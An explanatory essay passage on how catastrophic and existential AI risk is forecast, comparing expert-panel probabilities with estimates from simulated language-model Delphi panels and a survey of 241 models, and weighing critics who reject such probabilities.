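Published risk figures can differ enormously because people are forecasting different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. For 18 of them, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The study counted outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. The panel's figure for 2030 was 0.3%, but that was for the death of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people.

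The study's figures are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If a single event could count under many of the headings, such as cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, that probability could be only slightly above 10%.

For a still lower threshold, experts on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They placed a quarter of that probability before the end of 2031 and half before the end of 2035, which implies chances of about 16% and 31%. Forecasters can build a track record on questions like this within a decade. Using that record to judge forecasts of far larger disasters requires an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they become deadlier, and there are no past AI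 catastrophes from which to estimate that rate.

AIRO also has intermediate levels, which are easy to mistake for death tolls. Its forecasts of incidents such as epidemics and cyberattacks count economic damage as well as deaths, so $220 billion in damage reaches the same threshold as 100,000 deaths.

### Language models in place of expert panels

When no outcome is available, researchers often compare a model with human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) imitates the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read a summary of one another's arguments and then revise their estimates. Each panel consisted of five copies of one language model, instructed to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

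Lorenz and Fritz began with quantities they could verify, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. Given the other agents' results, panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated a missing success rate with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The models were using real knowledge of the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimates and results on one set of tasks fell from 0.97 to −0.22.

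They then turned to three expert studies of quantities that nobody can observe. In one, two panels of experts estimated how likely attackers would be to develop malware successfully with the help of AI systems of various abilities. The panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 was only 5.0 points from the first panel, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from the second. The model's measured agreement with experts therefore depends on which experts the researchers recruited.

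One disagreement in the second study came from the wording of a question about the size of ransom payments. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they wanted the amount paid by victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. This is a practical reason for people who use AI forecasts of catastrophe to read the explanations as well as the numbers.

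The third study compared estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Under strong warming, both models estimated a rise of about 65 millimetres by 2050, while the human experts estimated 120. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. Across the three studies, models and people agreed most closely near known starting values and diverged as the extrapolation grew longer. Forecasts of catastrophe in 2050 or 2100 are long extrapolations with no known starting value.

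The simulated panels also gave a false impression of consensus. In the ransomware study, different specialists simulated by the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by 0.5 after reading the summary. The same specialist simulated by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Comparing several models therefore shows the uncertainty better than simulating more specialists with one model. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with experts only as corroboration, and write of their tests that "none of these can deliver final proof".

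### Agreement without independent judgment

Models may agree with experts because they were trained on the experts' writing. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models without web access for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question came from a survey of AI researchers and set no deadline.

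| | Median | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |

The models were much closer to one another than the researchers were, and models released after early March 2026 were closer still. It would be a mistake to treat them as 241 separate judgments. Kauk considers it unlikely that the answers are independent and thinks they probably reflect an average of what people have written, as modified by the companies' training. In 18% of the answers, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. AIRO's models can look up the expert panel's published forecasts before giving their own, but they do not simply repeat those forecasts, since their own figures are higher.

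More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, typically 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million input tokens and 13.2% for one costing $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, so a dashboard that selects the most capable models may report higher risks than one that samples models at random. If more capable models assess the danger more accurately, their estimates deserve more weight. But their estimates may also just reflect more of what worried experts write, and Kauk's data cannot separate these explanations. Longer reasoning barely changed the central estimate but raised the upper end of the models' plausible range.

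Even if a model independently reaches the same forecast as experts, its forecast is accurate only if theirs is. If the true risk by 2050 were 0.2%, a model's estimate that matched the panel's 2% would be ten times too high. The experts underestimated recent AI progress, so their risk estimates may also be too low. This is weak evidence, though, because the danger depends on safeguards and people's reactions as well as on capability.

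Some critics reject such probabilities altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI is too unlike past events for anyone to estimate its probability from experience, and that no theory exists from which to deduce it. The paper accepts that past technical breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative lessons, but argues that they cannot justify a number that governments should act on. The arithmetic of rare events supports the critics' doubts about the level of risk. Neither a long period without a catastrophe nor a set of coherent answers could show that 6% is a better estimate than 0.6%.

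Comparisons between a model's forecasts may be more useful than the probabilities themselves. If a model overstated every risk tenfold, its estimate that faster AI progress multiplies the risk by 1.42 would be unaffected, because the error would cancel out. A government deciding where to spend a fixed safety budget could then use the ratio without trusting either probability. But the error cancels only if the model exaggerates the risk by the same factor with and without faster progress. A model that associates faster progress with alarming articles might exaggerate more in the faster scenario, and its forecasts could still be coherent.
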